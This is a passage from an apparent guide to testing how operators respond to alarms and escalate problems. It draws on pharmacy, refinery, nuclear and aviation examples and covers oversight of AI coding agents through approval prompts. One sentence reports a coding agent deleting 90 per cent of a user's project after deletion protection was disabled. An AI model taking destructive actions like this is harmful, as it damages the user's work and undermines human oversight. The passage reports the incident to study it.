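|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 995 | 9% | 5 |
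| Better program, with a 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 199 | 32% | 5 |
| Original with a stricter threshold, also 1% | 83 | 199 | 29% | 17 |

The last row uses the bell-curve model from signal detection theory. A supplier can reach a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent just by making the program less sensitive to warning signs. The pharmacists would notice little difference between this program and the better one, but 17 faults would pass without an alarm instead of five. A hospital should ask for the hit rate whenever a supplier announces fewer false alarms. It should also ask what the supplier means by "false-alarm rate", since some people use the term for the share of alarms that are false. By that definition, the original program's rate is 91 per cent rather than 5 per cent.

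Designers accept many false alarms to miss as few faults as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes how operators trust the system less, respond more slowly and respond to fewer alarms as false alarms accumulate. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Responding to alarms less often can be reasonable. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, a pharmacist with the original program spends about 23 minutes for each real fault she finds. That is worthwhile for blood thinners, but perhaps not for an interaction that causes mild nausea. So a tester can't treat every unchecked alarm as neglect. An unchecked alarm is clearly a failure when the possible harm justified the check and the operator had time to make it.

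#### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system influences operators even when it is silent. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it doesn't. Frequent false alarms give operators a reason to comply less, while missed faults give them a reason to rely less. Wiczorek and Meyer measure both as changes in the operator's criterion, c:

compliance = c without the system − c when the alarm sounds

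reliance = c when the alarm is silent − c without the system

Suppose a pharmacist working without the program catches 84 per cent of faulty orders and wrongly queries 16 per cent of sound ones, which gives a criterion of 0. When the alarm sounds, she catches 93 per cent and wrongly queries 31 per cent, so her criterion falls to −0.5. When the alarm is silent, she catches 69 per cent and wrongly queries 7 per cent, so her criterion rises to 0.5. Her compliance and her reliance are both 0.5, and her ability to tell faulty orders from sound ones is the same in all three cases (d' = 2).

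High reliance is not a problem in itself, but it leads to omission errors when the system misses a fault. Ordinary work includes too few missed faults to measure reliance. Only five faults in the 20,000 orders above come without an alarm, so the tester has to plant more.

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, 80 students identified faulty products by the length of a bar on the screen. Half had an alarm system that was right 90 per cent of the time, which was better than they could manage alone. The others had one that was right only 70 per cent of the time, which was worse. Students used the better system too little, but telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in it and improved their results. Students with the weaker system used it even when they were given this feedback.

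Wiczorek and Meyer regard use of the weaker system as misuse, which is debatable. If its errors were independent of the students' own, it still gave them useful evidence, and they should have complied with it to some extent, though less than with the better system. Half of the products were faulty, so even the weaker system's alarms were real 70 per cent of the time. Students might have behaved quite differently if only 9 per cent of the alarms had been real.

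#### Experiments that disagree

Driving studies seem to conflict on the effects of false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites repeated findings of a cry-wolf effect. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning system than without one, even though the system's false-alarm rate was above 20 per cent.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a warning that gives false alarms can be less effective than a reliable one but still better than no warning. A hospital choosing between two alarm programs needs to know how they compare with each other, while one deciding whether to switch off its only program needs to know how it compares with no alarm. The simulator results may not extend to alarms that are nearly always false.

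Earlier alarms can make responses faster but less accurate. Song and Wolfe had 46 young drivers watch short dashcam videos and report, as fast as they could, whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Drivers located the hazard an average of 77 milliseconds after it began when beeps came half a second before it, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard began together. Even beeps that came a tenth of a second after the hazard began produced faster answers than no beeps. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

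Every video in that experiment contained a hazard, so none of the beeps was a false alarm. On the road, a system that warns earlier has less evidence and will be wrong more often. The same is true of a pharmacy program that raises an alarm when a kidney result begins to worsen rather than once it is clearly abnormal. A tester comparing alarm thresholds should therefore record both how much time each one gives the operator and how many false alarms it adds.

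### When alarms come too fast

Operators can also stop responding because they can't keep up. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate considers fewer than one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable for a control room in steady operation, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. During a major disturbance, two to ten alarms a minute are hard to cope with, and above ten the operator will probably abandon the alarm system. These limits may be too high for a pharmacist, who also has orders to check.

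The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed hours of such overload. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units on the morning of 24 July 1994, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which they tried to keep running. A valve there was closed, but the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose only outlet was the pressure relief system.

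The liquid then reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas and was not designed for so much liquid. About five hours after the trouble began, an outlet pipe failed at the flare knock-out drum, a vessel meant to catch liquid before it reaches the flame. Roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The last fires went out two days later.

Staff had faced what HSE calls a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms as one reason staff responded less effectively, along with screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed. The accident therefore doesn't show that fewer alarms alone would have prevented the explosion.

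It does show why both too little and too much suppression can be dangerous. Hiding the alarms that merely followed from the storm might have made the important ones easier to find. But rules that depended on the position of the faulty valve could have hidden the wrong alarms. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends that the most important alarms, such as a high liquid level in the flare knock-out drum, have fixed places on a display that is always in view.

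#### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a later study of an alarm flood in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, were split into four groups. The first group saw every alarm in white and had its emergency procedures on paper. The second saw alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and procedures on a screen, and the fourth had both plus an AI system that detected faults early and recommended a shortened list of steps.

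Each volunteer dealt with three faults. The hardest was a failed temperature controller, which set off a flood of alarms. The volunteer had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a worker in the plant should have repaired the cooling system.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed the logs of 87 volunteers in *Managing the unexpected*. During the alarm flood, the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures made fewer errors than the group with white alarms, although both had about the same number of alarms. The group with fewer errors also silenced and acknowledged more alarms, so a tester who treated silencing as neglect would have wrongly ranked it below the other group.

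For the two easier faults, volunteers with the AI recovered faster and had fewer alarms than those with on-screen procedures alone. During the flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Two statistical models of each group's chance of success in the flood gave conflicting results about the AI.

| Group | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
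|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression ranks the AI group third, and the Bayesian network ranks it first. The regression uses a single coefficient for group, which treats the four set-ups as equal steps on a scale, so it could hardly have ranked the AI group first when that group was second on the scale. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction, but the AI group had only 21 people, so one person's result changes its success rate by about 5 percentage points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the AI helped during the flood.

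The AI group's results also include people who made little use of the AI. Another 2024 paper by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, reports that several volunteers didn't immediately notice the AI's suggestions and that many preferred the ordinary procedures. Some tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Testers need to log whether operators opened and followed the advice so they can tell whether poor results came from bad advice or from operators not using it.

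During the flood, a supervisor told volunteers to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none focused on it exclusively. An instruction to ignore lower-priority alarms may not work while those alarms are still flashing. In another incident, a volunteer who wanted to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same blue as the "Close" button, and a log would record this mistake as a quick, decisive response.

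### What to measure

Testers can take five measures from logs and exercises. People can improve each one without making anyone safer, sometimes unintentionally.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per hour | Alarms shown to each operator, counted in ten-minute periods | Engineers raise thresholds, hide more alarms or merge several into one |
| Share shelved, and for how long | Hours that alarms spent on the shelf, divided by all the hours they should have been active | Staff restore alarms before an audit, or change an alarm's limit so that it never sounds |
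| Acknowledgement without action | Share of acknowledged real alarms that the operator did not investigate or act on before the deadline | Operators open the evidence and close it unread, or leave alarms unacknowledged |
| Time to correct action | Time from the alarm to the action that would prevent the harm | Testers leave out operators who never acted |
| Real faults missed while their alarm was suppressed | Missed faults with a hidden alarm, divided by all real faults | Nobody looks for faults behind hidden alarms, so the count stays near zero |

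An hourly average can mask an alarm flood. A control room with 144 alarms in a day averages six an hour, which looks manageable, but 100 of them may have come in the same ten minutes. Counting alarms both before and after suppression shows whether operators saw fewer because there were fewer false alarms or because the system suppressed more.

The share of alarms shelved can be just as misleading. If a pharmacy has 200 types of alarm and one stays shelved all year, the share is only 0.5 per cent, even if that alarm is the only one for overdoses of blood thinners. The tester should also list the longest-shelved alarms and how serious each one is. The log should record every renewal, because an operator can keep an alarm shelved all night by renewing a one-hour limit. Some frequently shelved alarms need repair, and a hospital that punishes staff for shelving may never learn which ones.

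When an operator acknowledges an alarm but doesn't act, the result is hard to interpret unless someone knows whether the alarm was real. The operator may have correctly decided that nothing needed doing, and that decision leaves no record. Planted faults solve this because the tester knows the right response. A very short time between alarm and acknowledgement suggests that the operator didn't check the evidence, since nobody can read a screen of it in half a second.

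Leaving out operators who never acted can make a poor response look excellent. If six of ten pharmacists correct the dose after two minutes and the other four never do, the average among those who acted is two minutes. It is clearer to report that 60 per cent acted before the deadline and then give their times. Response time should also be measured to the correct action, not the first one. In the Bayesian network of Amazu and colleagues, the time to an operator's first intervention did not help predict failure. The number of alarms predicted failure best, but that number is partly a result of failure, because an operator who loses control of a plant sets off more alarms.

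The last measure requires a record of the hidden alarms and an independent search for faults. For example, a specialist can recheck a sample of orders whose alarms the program or the pharmacist hid. If the alarms were filtered, the hospital first has to run the detector again on the stored orders.

Following the same faults from start to finish shows where protection is lost. Suppose a tester plants 100 faulty orders. The program raises an alarm for 95, suppression hides 15 of those alarms, and pharmacists act in time on 60 of the 80 they see. Leaving aside faults that pharmacists notice without an alarm, the system stops 60 of the 100. Better detection could stop at most five more. Retraining might help with the 20 faults whose alarms pharmacists saw but didn't act on in time, but not with the 15 whose alarms were hidden.

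Operators should start an alarm exercise with their own settings, including any alarms they have shelved. If the tester resets the program to its defaults, the exercise will measure an alarm system the operators don't use. The mix of real and false alarms should also match what operators see on the job.

### Approval prompts from AI agents

People who supervise AI coding agents face a similar stream of interruptions when the agents ask for permission to run commands. If one of 300 requests in a session would do harm, 0.3 per cent of the prompts are real alarms, compared with 9 per cent in the pharmacy example. Many users turn the prompts off, which is popularly called "YOLO mode".

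An approval prompt warns the user and makes the agent wait for an answer. Turning prompts off removes both the warning and the pause that gives the user a chance to prevent harm, like filtering an alarm and inhibiting the shutdown it triggers. Some prompts also let the user permanently approve a type of command, which amounts to shelving an alarm with no end time.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In one case, a user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

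The 80 reports don't show how risky automatic approval is. Only 158 of the 290 describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. People also don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong, and nobody knows how many of those used automatic approval. Prompts might not have prevented the damage either, since a user who has already approved 200 requests may well approve the next one without reading it.

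Even a careful user can't always judge an approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that the prompt gave too little information in 31 of the reports. It typically showed the command but not what the command would do to the user's files. Running a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. If a tester plants a harmful command that the user could not have recognised from the evidence available, a miss is a sign of a flaw in the prompt rather than neglect by the user.

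Zhong and colleagues built a file system that prompts users less often. It holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them, and it interrupts mainly when the agent tries to reach sensitive files, such as passwords. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Each remaining prompt should therefore be more worth reading, but users may still skim a long list of changes at the end, so a test has to include that final review.

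The measures for alarms need little adaptation for permission prompts. Testers can count prompts per hour, the share of actions that run without one, the age of each standing permission, and the time users take to approve. They should run the exercise on a disposable copy of the project, with the user's own permissions left in place. Some planted actions should trigger a prompt, and others should be of a kind the user permanently approved months ago.

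## Measuring escalation

Operators can't always fix the problems they notice. The pharmacist left the specialist a message about the premature baby's order, but the baby still got the medicine. A log that recorded only whether she had escalated would show a success. A tester has to score each step of the escalation separately to find out what went wrong.

| Step | When the clock stops | What counts as correct | The pharmacist that evening |
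|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | She holds or marks the order | She identifies what is wrong | She suspected an error but wasn't sure |
| Judging its severity | She gives it an urgency | Her rating matches the experts' | She asked for a look "when possible" |
| Deciding to escalate | She starts a call or message | She escalates if the case requires it | She did |
| Reaching the right person with the right information | That person has the message | The message gives the patient, dose, concern and deadline | She chose the right person but left out the dose and deadline |
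| Getting a response | Someone changes or confirms the order | This happens before the harm | Nobody responded in time |

The clock for the whole sequence starts when the evidence becomes available, even if the operator hasn't looked at it yet.

Recognition and judgment leave few traces in a log. Testers can add a button that marks an order as doubtful and asks how urgent it is, but a button that operators don't have at work may remind them to escalate. Testers can instead ask operators about each case straight after the session. If neither is practical, scoring recognition, judgment and decision as one step is better than guessing which of them failed.

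Small failure rates at each step add up. If operators get each of three steps right 90 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, they get all three right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With five steps, the figure is 59 per cent. To get all five right 90 per cent of the time, operators would need to get each one right about 98 per cent of the time.

The steps are seldom independent, because a bad hour can cause failures at several of them. If three steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the overall rate could be as low as 70 per cent, if the failures all fall on different cases, or as high as 90 per cent, if they all fall on the same ones. A tester can avoid assuming independence by calculating each rate only among the cases that passed the previous steps. If pharmacists recognise 80 of 100 problems, escalate 60 of those 80 and get a timely response to 45 of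 those 60, the rates are 80, 75 and 75 per cent. Their product is the overall rate of 45 per cent, whether or not the steps are independent.

### How American nuclear plants score escalation

US nuclear plants have measured something similar for more than two decades. When readings cross a written threshold, called an emergency action level, staff must declare an emergency of the right class and notify state or local authorities. In the most serious cases they must also recommend how to protect the public, for example by evacuating an area. The Drill/Exercise Performance indicator is the percentage of these tasks that staff perform on time and accurately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to help decide how closely to supervise each plant.

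The NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry association, wrote the scoring rules together. The rules described here are from NEI (2013), which plants used until the end of 2024. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, a new revision applies to data from January 2025.

Each task that a drill, exercise or real emergency requires is an "opportunity". A general emergency, the most serious class, normally includes four.

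| Opportunity | Timely | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the emergency, or raising its class | Within 15 minutes of available readings reaching the action level | The class fits the event under the plant's emergency plan |
| Notifying the authorities of the class | First contact with a state or local agency within 15 minutes of the classification | The required entries on the notification form are correct |
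| Developing a protective recommendation | Within 15 minutes of the data becoming available | The recommendation fits the event under the plan |
| Notifying the authorities of the recommendation | First contact within 15 minutes of developing it | The required entries on the form are correct |

Staff can therefore take 30 minutes from the first clear reading to the first outside contact and still score two successes. But NEI warns that the time for classification is not a grace period to repair the plant and avoid declaring an emergency. According to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)*, inspectors judge whether the declaration itself was prompt, even if a plant's procedure treats it as incomplete until someone has filled in the form.

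Several of the rules would suit a test of whether operators catch AI errors. Plants must say in advance which drills will count, and can't drop a result because it was poor. If an exercise controller prompts someone towards the right answer, the opportunity counts as a failure. Overlooking an available reading is also a failure, but the event doesn't count if the reading was unavailable. Declaring an emergency when no action level has been reached counts as a missed opportunity, although staff can still earn a success for the notification that follows.

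#### The thresholds

The indicator covers the previous eight quarters. In NEI's worked example, staff succeeded in 75 of 84 opportunities, or 89.3 per cent. That puts the plant in the White band, below 90 per cent, where the NRC increases its oversight. One more success would have put it in the Green band, where the company makes its own corrections under routine inspection. In the Yellow band, below 70 per cent, the NRC gets involved in the corrections. There is no Red band because NRC staff thought inspections were a better way to identify performance that bad.

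The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency arrived at these figures. Its staff used inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, which listed only problems. They assumed that each exercise had offered ten opportunities and that anything the inspectors hadn't criticised had gone well. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96 per cent. For the standard deviation, they used the square root of the success rate, which they gave as 9.7. Subtracting this once from 96 and rounding up gave 90 per cent, and subtracting it three times and rounding up gave 70 per cent.

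The square root of a percentage is not a standard deviation, and the same method would have given 98 percentage points if the staff had written the rate as 0.96 instead of 96. The NRC concedes that the analysis lacked rigour, and the 90 per cent threshold rests on the judgment of experts from the agency, the states and the industry. If failures were independent, the score of an average plant with 120 opportunities in two years would have a standard deviation of less than 2 points, so 90 per cent is quite lenient. The true variation is probably larger, because failures in the same drill often share a cause.

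A hospital shouldn't adopt the 90 per cent figure just because nuclear plants use it. The figure also applies to each task, not to each emergency. If staff got each of the four tasks in a general emergency right 90 per cent of the time, and the tasks were independent, they would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time.

The scoring rules can hide even more. They count a missed classification as only one failure, because the notification and the recommendation depend on it. Suppose a plant runs ten drills with one general emergency each, and staff miss the emergency completely in three. The other seven yield 28 successes. If the later tasks in the three failed drills are not counted, the score is 28 out of 31, or 90.3 per cent. That puts the plant in the Green band, even though nobody would have warned the authorities in three of the ten emergencies.

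The NRC originally considered separate indicators for classifications, notifications and recommendations. But it expected a typical plant to have only about 60 opportunities a year to perform these tasks, about five of them for recommendations, so a single failure would have lowered the two-year recommendation score by about 10 points. Merging the indicators produced a steadier figure but made it harder to see which task was going wrong, which the agency accepted because it expected companies to diagnose their own problems. A hospital that runs its own test has to do the diagnosis itself, so it should keep the steps separate and pool several operators' results to get steadier figures.

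Plants can also improve their scores by running more drills. The plant in the worked example could return to the Green band with six more successes, which would bring it to 81 out of 90. The NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities but decided that extra practice was desirable. In a hospital, testers should make sure any added cases are as hard as the original ones.

Percentages work badly for small teams. In a draft for new types of reactor, which will produce less drill data, Young (2023), in *Request for NRC Staff Feedback on Proposed Metrics*, suggests counting failed objectives instead. Each indicator has two objectives, and staff attempt each at least twice in two years. Two or more failures turn the indicator yellow. With four independent attempts, the indicator would turn yellow about 5 per cent of the time for a team that normally succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts, and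 about 35 per cent of the time for a team that succeeds on 70 per cent. The rule is easy to understand and rarely flags a good team, but a green result is weak evidence that a team is good.

#### The dispute over notification forms

The notification form includes entries for the class of emergency, the wind direction, the affected areas and the date. Under the 2013 rules, an error in any required entry generally fails the whole notification, although evaluators can overlook a small error about the wind if it wouldn't lead to a wrong recommendation.

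NEI (2018) objected that this treats a wrong date as seriously as a wrong emergency class. NEI proposed always scoring the entries that authorities generally need to protect the public, such as the class, the recommendation and whether radiation is escaping. Plants would score others, such as the wind and the date, only if the local authorities said they needed them. Staff would still have to review and correct every error. The proposal would make scores harder to compare between plants, but NEI pointed out that the forms already differed. A ruling titled "EP DEP Whitepaper", which the NRC put into effect on 22 May 2019, probably settled the matter. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* list it among the changes in the current revision.

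Inspectors apply a different test from the 2013 indicator. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), a plant shows that it can notify in time if the outside organisations named in its plan learn at least the class of emergency within 15 minutes of the declaration. A prompt call that gave the wrong date would pass this test but could fail the indicator. A plant that reached the first agency after 14 minutes and the others after 25 would meet the indicator's time limit but miss the inspectors'.

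NEI's principle is sensible for the pharmacy, provided that the people who receive escalations choose which entries are essential. The specialist probably can't act without knowing the patient, the medicine, the dose, the concern and the deadline, so a message that omits any of these should fail. A misspelt ward name should go on a list of things to correct.

### A score sheet for AI operators

For each test case, specialists first decide whether the operator should escalate, to whom and by when. The test must include some cases that need no escalation, so that it can measure needless escalations as well as missed ones. This invented sheet covers eight cases handled by one pharmacist.

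| Case | Escalation needed? | What she did | Decision | Message | Answer in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose for a premature baby | Yes, within 30 minutes | Phoned after 8 minutes with the dose and deadline | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys | Yes, within 60 minutes | Sent a message after 20 minutes without the kidney results | Correct | Wrong | No |
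| Antibiotic with warfarin | Yes, within 2 hours | Approved it without noticing the problem | Missed | – | – |
| Conflicting instructions for a child's chemotherapy | Yes, within 60 minutes | Noted the conflict but left it for the next shift | Missed | – | – |
| High morphine dose with a documented reason | No | Phoned the specialist | Needless | Correct | Yes |
| Paracetamol ordered twice | No, she can correct it | Removed the duplicate | Correct | – | – |
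| Unusual antibiotic dose that fits the guideline | No | Checked the guideline and approved it | Correct | – | – |
| Routine order that the AI marks as uncertain | No | Checked the evidence and approved it | Correct | – | – |

She escalated two of the four cases that needed it (50 per cent), and only one of the four got an answer in time (25 per cent). She also escalated one of the four that didn't need it (25 per cent). The tester should report all three percentages. They are very rough with so few cases, but the method is the same for a larger test.

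Under the nuclear rules, the same sheet would score four successes out of eight opportunities, or 50 per cent. That is twice the share of serious problems that got an answer in time, because the good phone call about the morphine counts as a success. The nuclear score also leaves out the three cases in which she rightly decided not to escalate. Needless escalations therefore lower the score, but it can't be used to work out how often operators make them.

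The two missed cases need different remedies. She may need better information about the warfarin order or more time to look at it. She saw the problem with the chemotherapy order, so more training in spotting errors probably wouldn't help. She may need a clear rule that conflicting instructions can't wait for the next shift.

Some escalations scored as needless may be reasonable caution. Nuclear evaluators can accept a classification that departs from the script if it fits the event as participants saw it and follows the emergency plan, but they must record their reasons. A hospital could do the same, ideally with an evaluator who doesn't know which pharmacist escalated.

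### Missed and needless escalations

Operators can miss fewer problems by escalating on weaker evidence, but they will then escalate more cases that have no problem. Gan and Gan describe this as an option for when an automated checker breaks down. In their simulated illustration, operators without the checker detect 50.0 per cent of errors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 78.9 per cent at a 20 per cent rate, with the same sensitivity (d'). The d' they would need to catch 90 per cent of errors falls from 2.93 at the lower false-alarm rate to 2.12 at the higher one.

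Escalations take up the time of whoever receives them. Suppose that 1 per cent of the pharmacy's orders need a specialist, that pharmacists escalate every order they think is faulty, and that each escalation takes the specialist five minutes.

| Per 1,000 orders | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Problems escalated | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Problems missed | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Needless escalations | 49.5 | 198 |
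| Specialist's time | 4.5 hours | 17 hours |

Each extra problem caught comes with about 51 more needless escalations, so the hospital could ask pharmacists to escalate on slight suspicion only for the most dangerous medicines.

A tester also has to check whether the specialist can keep up. At 40 orders an hour, the higher escalation rate takes about 41 minutes of the specialist's time per hour. At a peak of 90 orders an hour, it takes about 93 minutes, so the queue keeps growing and urgent cases wait behind needless ones. The specialist may also start to skim the messages, since fewer than 4 per cent concern a real problem, compared with 9 per cent at the lower rate. More escalations could then mean fewer problems solved in time, but a test that ends when the operator presses "send" would record only the improvement in escalation.

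### Time needed and time available

Sherry and Bashatah's *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* compares the time from a trigger until harm occurs with the time from the same trigger until the operator's intervention takes effect. The second time includes detecting the problem, reacting and waiting for the machine to respond. For the baby's order, the intervention takes effect only when someone has stopped the nurse, so the second time must also include the specialist's response time.

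The time taken to resolve an escalation and the time until harm both vary, so comparing their averages can be misleading. Suppose that resolving an escalation takes 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the harm would occur after 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The average margin is eight minutes, but if both times are normally distributed and independent, about 15 per cent of escalations will finish too late. The tester should therefore report the share that finish late, and count any escalation that never gets a response as late.

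Sherry and Bashatah propose that interventions should finish late less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Showing this directly with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 independent attempts, with none late. They suggest simulating procedures instead, using a language model to help build the simulation from a user manual. This makes thousands of runs practical, but the result depends on the time assumed for each step.

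Sometimes no operator could have acted in time. In their study of autonomous vehicles, Sherry and Bashatah classify seven of ten rear-end crashes as impossible for the driver to prevent, because that would have required braking harder than 0.7 g. In the other three, harder braking could have prevented the collision. If a planted problem in a pharmacy test leaves less time than a competent pharmacist and specialist need, the system's design is at fault, and retraining the pharmacist won't change the result.

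Old assumptions about reaction times can also be too optimistic. US guidance for testing how pilots handle autopilot failures assumes that they take one second to detect the failure and three to react. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second figure to a 1968 document, from a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond, whereas airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. Pharmacists who have just heard that an escalation exercise is starting are similarly prepared, so their response times are a poor basis for a deadline.

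### Why people hold back

A pharmacist who escalates correctly in a drill may still stay silent at work. She may hesitate to call a specialist who was curt with her last week, and she may fear looking incompetent if the order turns out to be sound. In a drill, a needless call has few consequences for her, and she knows that the organisers probably want her to make it.

Drills can hide this reluctance by making the call easy. NEI lets someone play the outside official, and participants only have to show that they can use the equipment and pass on the message. A role-player who answers at once and thanks them won't reveal whether they would disturb an irritable specialist at eleven at night. A study could test this by randomly assigning some pharmacists to call the real on-call specialist and the rest to call a role-player, with the same cases. If the first group escalates less, the likely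 problem is the relationship with the specialist rather than a lack of knowledge. The specialists would have to agree to the calls beforehand without knowing when they will come.

Operators may also delay escalating because they don't know who has the authority to act. Nuclear plants make the shift manager responsible for classifying an emergency, but a pharmacist may not know whether she can stop an order herself or needs a doctor's permission. A drill won't reveal this uncertainty if its instructions tell her whom to call, so testers should leave that out and include a case that could belong to either of two departments. If five pharmacists call five different people, the hospital needs to clarify its rules before it judges anyone's performance. Hints from the exercise staff can also hide the uncertainty, and the NRC warns inspectors that prompting can mask a weakness.

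Hospitals can also look for hesitation without a drill. Many have rapid-response teams that ward staff can call when a patient's vital signs cross set limits. A tester can compare the patient's chart with the team's call log to calculate how often staff called and how long they waited. The pharmacy could set similar limits, such as requiring a call about any dose more than twice the usual maximum. The tester can't tell from these records whether someone didn't notice the problem or noticed but was afraid to call. To find out, the tester would have to ask them, preferably in confidence and soon after the event.

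Scoring can discourage escalation. If managers count needless escalations against individual pharmacists, saying nothing will often be the safest choice for a pharmacist who is unsure. The nuclear indicator scores the emergency organisation as a whole, and a hospital could likewise report needless escalations only for the whole team.

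## Running recurrent simulator exercises

Even a well-scored drill shows only how operators performed that day. The pharmacist might do well in March but badly in November, because she has lost the habit of checking doses herself or because the AI has begun to make mistakes she has never seen. Nuclear plants and airlines face the same problem, and their regulators require reactor operators and pilots to keep practising for as long as they do the job.

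### How reactor operators and pilots stay qualified

In the United States, a reactor operator's licence lasts six years. To keep it, operators must complete consecutive training programmes of no more than two years each, according to *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. They must also pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. Another part of the eCFR lists recognising alarms and interpreting instrument readings among the skills the test can sample.

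The regulations list 27 manoeuvres and faults for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including starting the reactor, losing coolant and losing electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system and a failure of the nuclear instruments, which are the closest equivalents to an AI that goes wrong. Operators can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. A plant can also replace the list with a programme based on an analysis of its operators' jobs, if the NRC approves.

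To stay active, operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague before resuming duty, including a full tour of the plant and shift handover procedures.

These rules were current in August 2026 but may change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the operator rules among those under revision. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that in September the agency proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation that would also cover existing plants.

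The equivalent rule for airline pilots is based on manoeuvres instead of hours. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, either in the air or in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing at the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient.

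A returning pilot therefore has to handle a difficult case, while a returning reactor operator might work 40 uneventful hours. A pharmacist back from a year's leave could work a supervised week without seeing any dangerous AI errors, so her hospital should plant a few such errors in her work.

Counting practice also reveals little about what people practised. Gan and Gan describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to include more manual flying in their operations, after an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. A pharmacist could likewise approve thousands of the AI's doses in a quarter without calculating one herself. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three things from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without the AI, a regular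 test without it, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how well people need to detect errors, not on hours.

### Turning exercises into data

The NRC once tried to learn about operators' mistakes from reports of real incidents. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) describes the project, which analysed about one incident a month and had covered about 20 when it closed in 2011. The project produced detailed accounts but no error rates, because nobody had counted how often operators did the same task correctly.

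Recurrent simulator training supplies many observations because crews normally train five or six times a year and many crews face the same scenario. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes software for recording the results, which the NRC developed with the company that runs the South Texas Project nuclear plant. The plant has used the software, called the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA), since 2012.

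Instructors first divide each scenario into training objectives. If a pump for emergency cooling water fails, for example, one objective is to detect the loss of water and another is to stop the diesel generators that depend on it. The instructors run through the scenario themselves and then describe the conditions for each objective, such as the workload, the time available and the state of the alarm panel. They do this before any crew attempts the scenario, so they can't describe a task as harder because a crew failed it. They revise the description only if the experience of all the crews shows it was wrong.

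After the session, the instructors rate the crew on each objective. *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database* (Azarm, Kim and colleagues, 2018) lists four ratings: excellent, satisfactory, satisfactory with deficiencies, and unsatisfactory. For the two lowest, staff also record what kind of error occurred, why it occurred, whether the crew recovered and how the error affected the rest of the scenario.

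One set of SACADA data contains 25,784 trials, each of them one crew's attempt at one objective. Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago (2018), in *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities from Simulator Sourced*, data, give these results:

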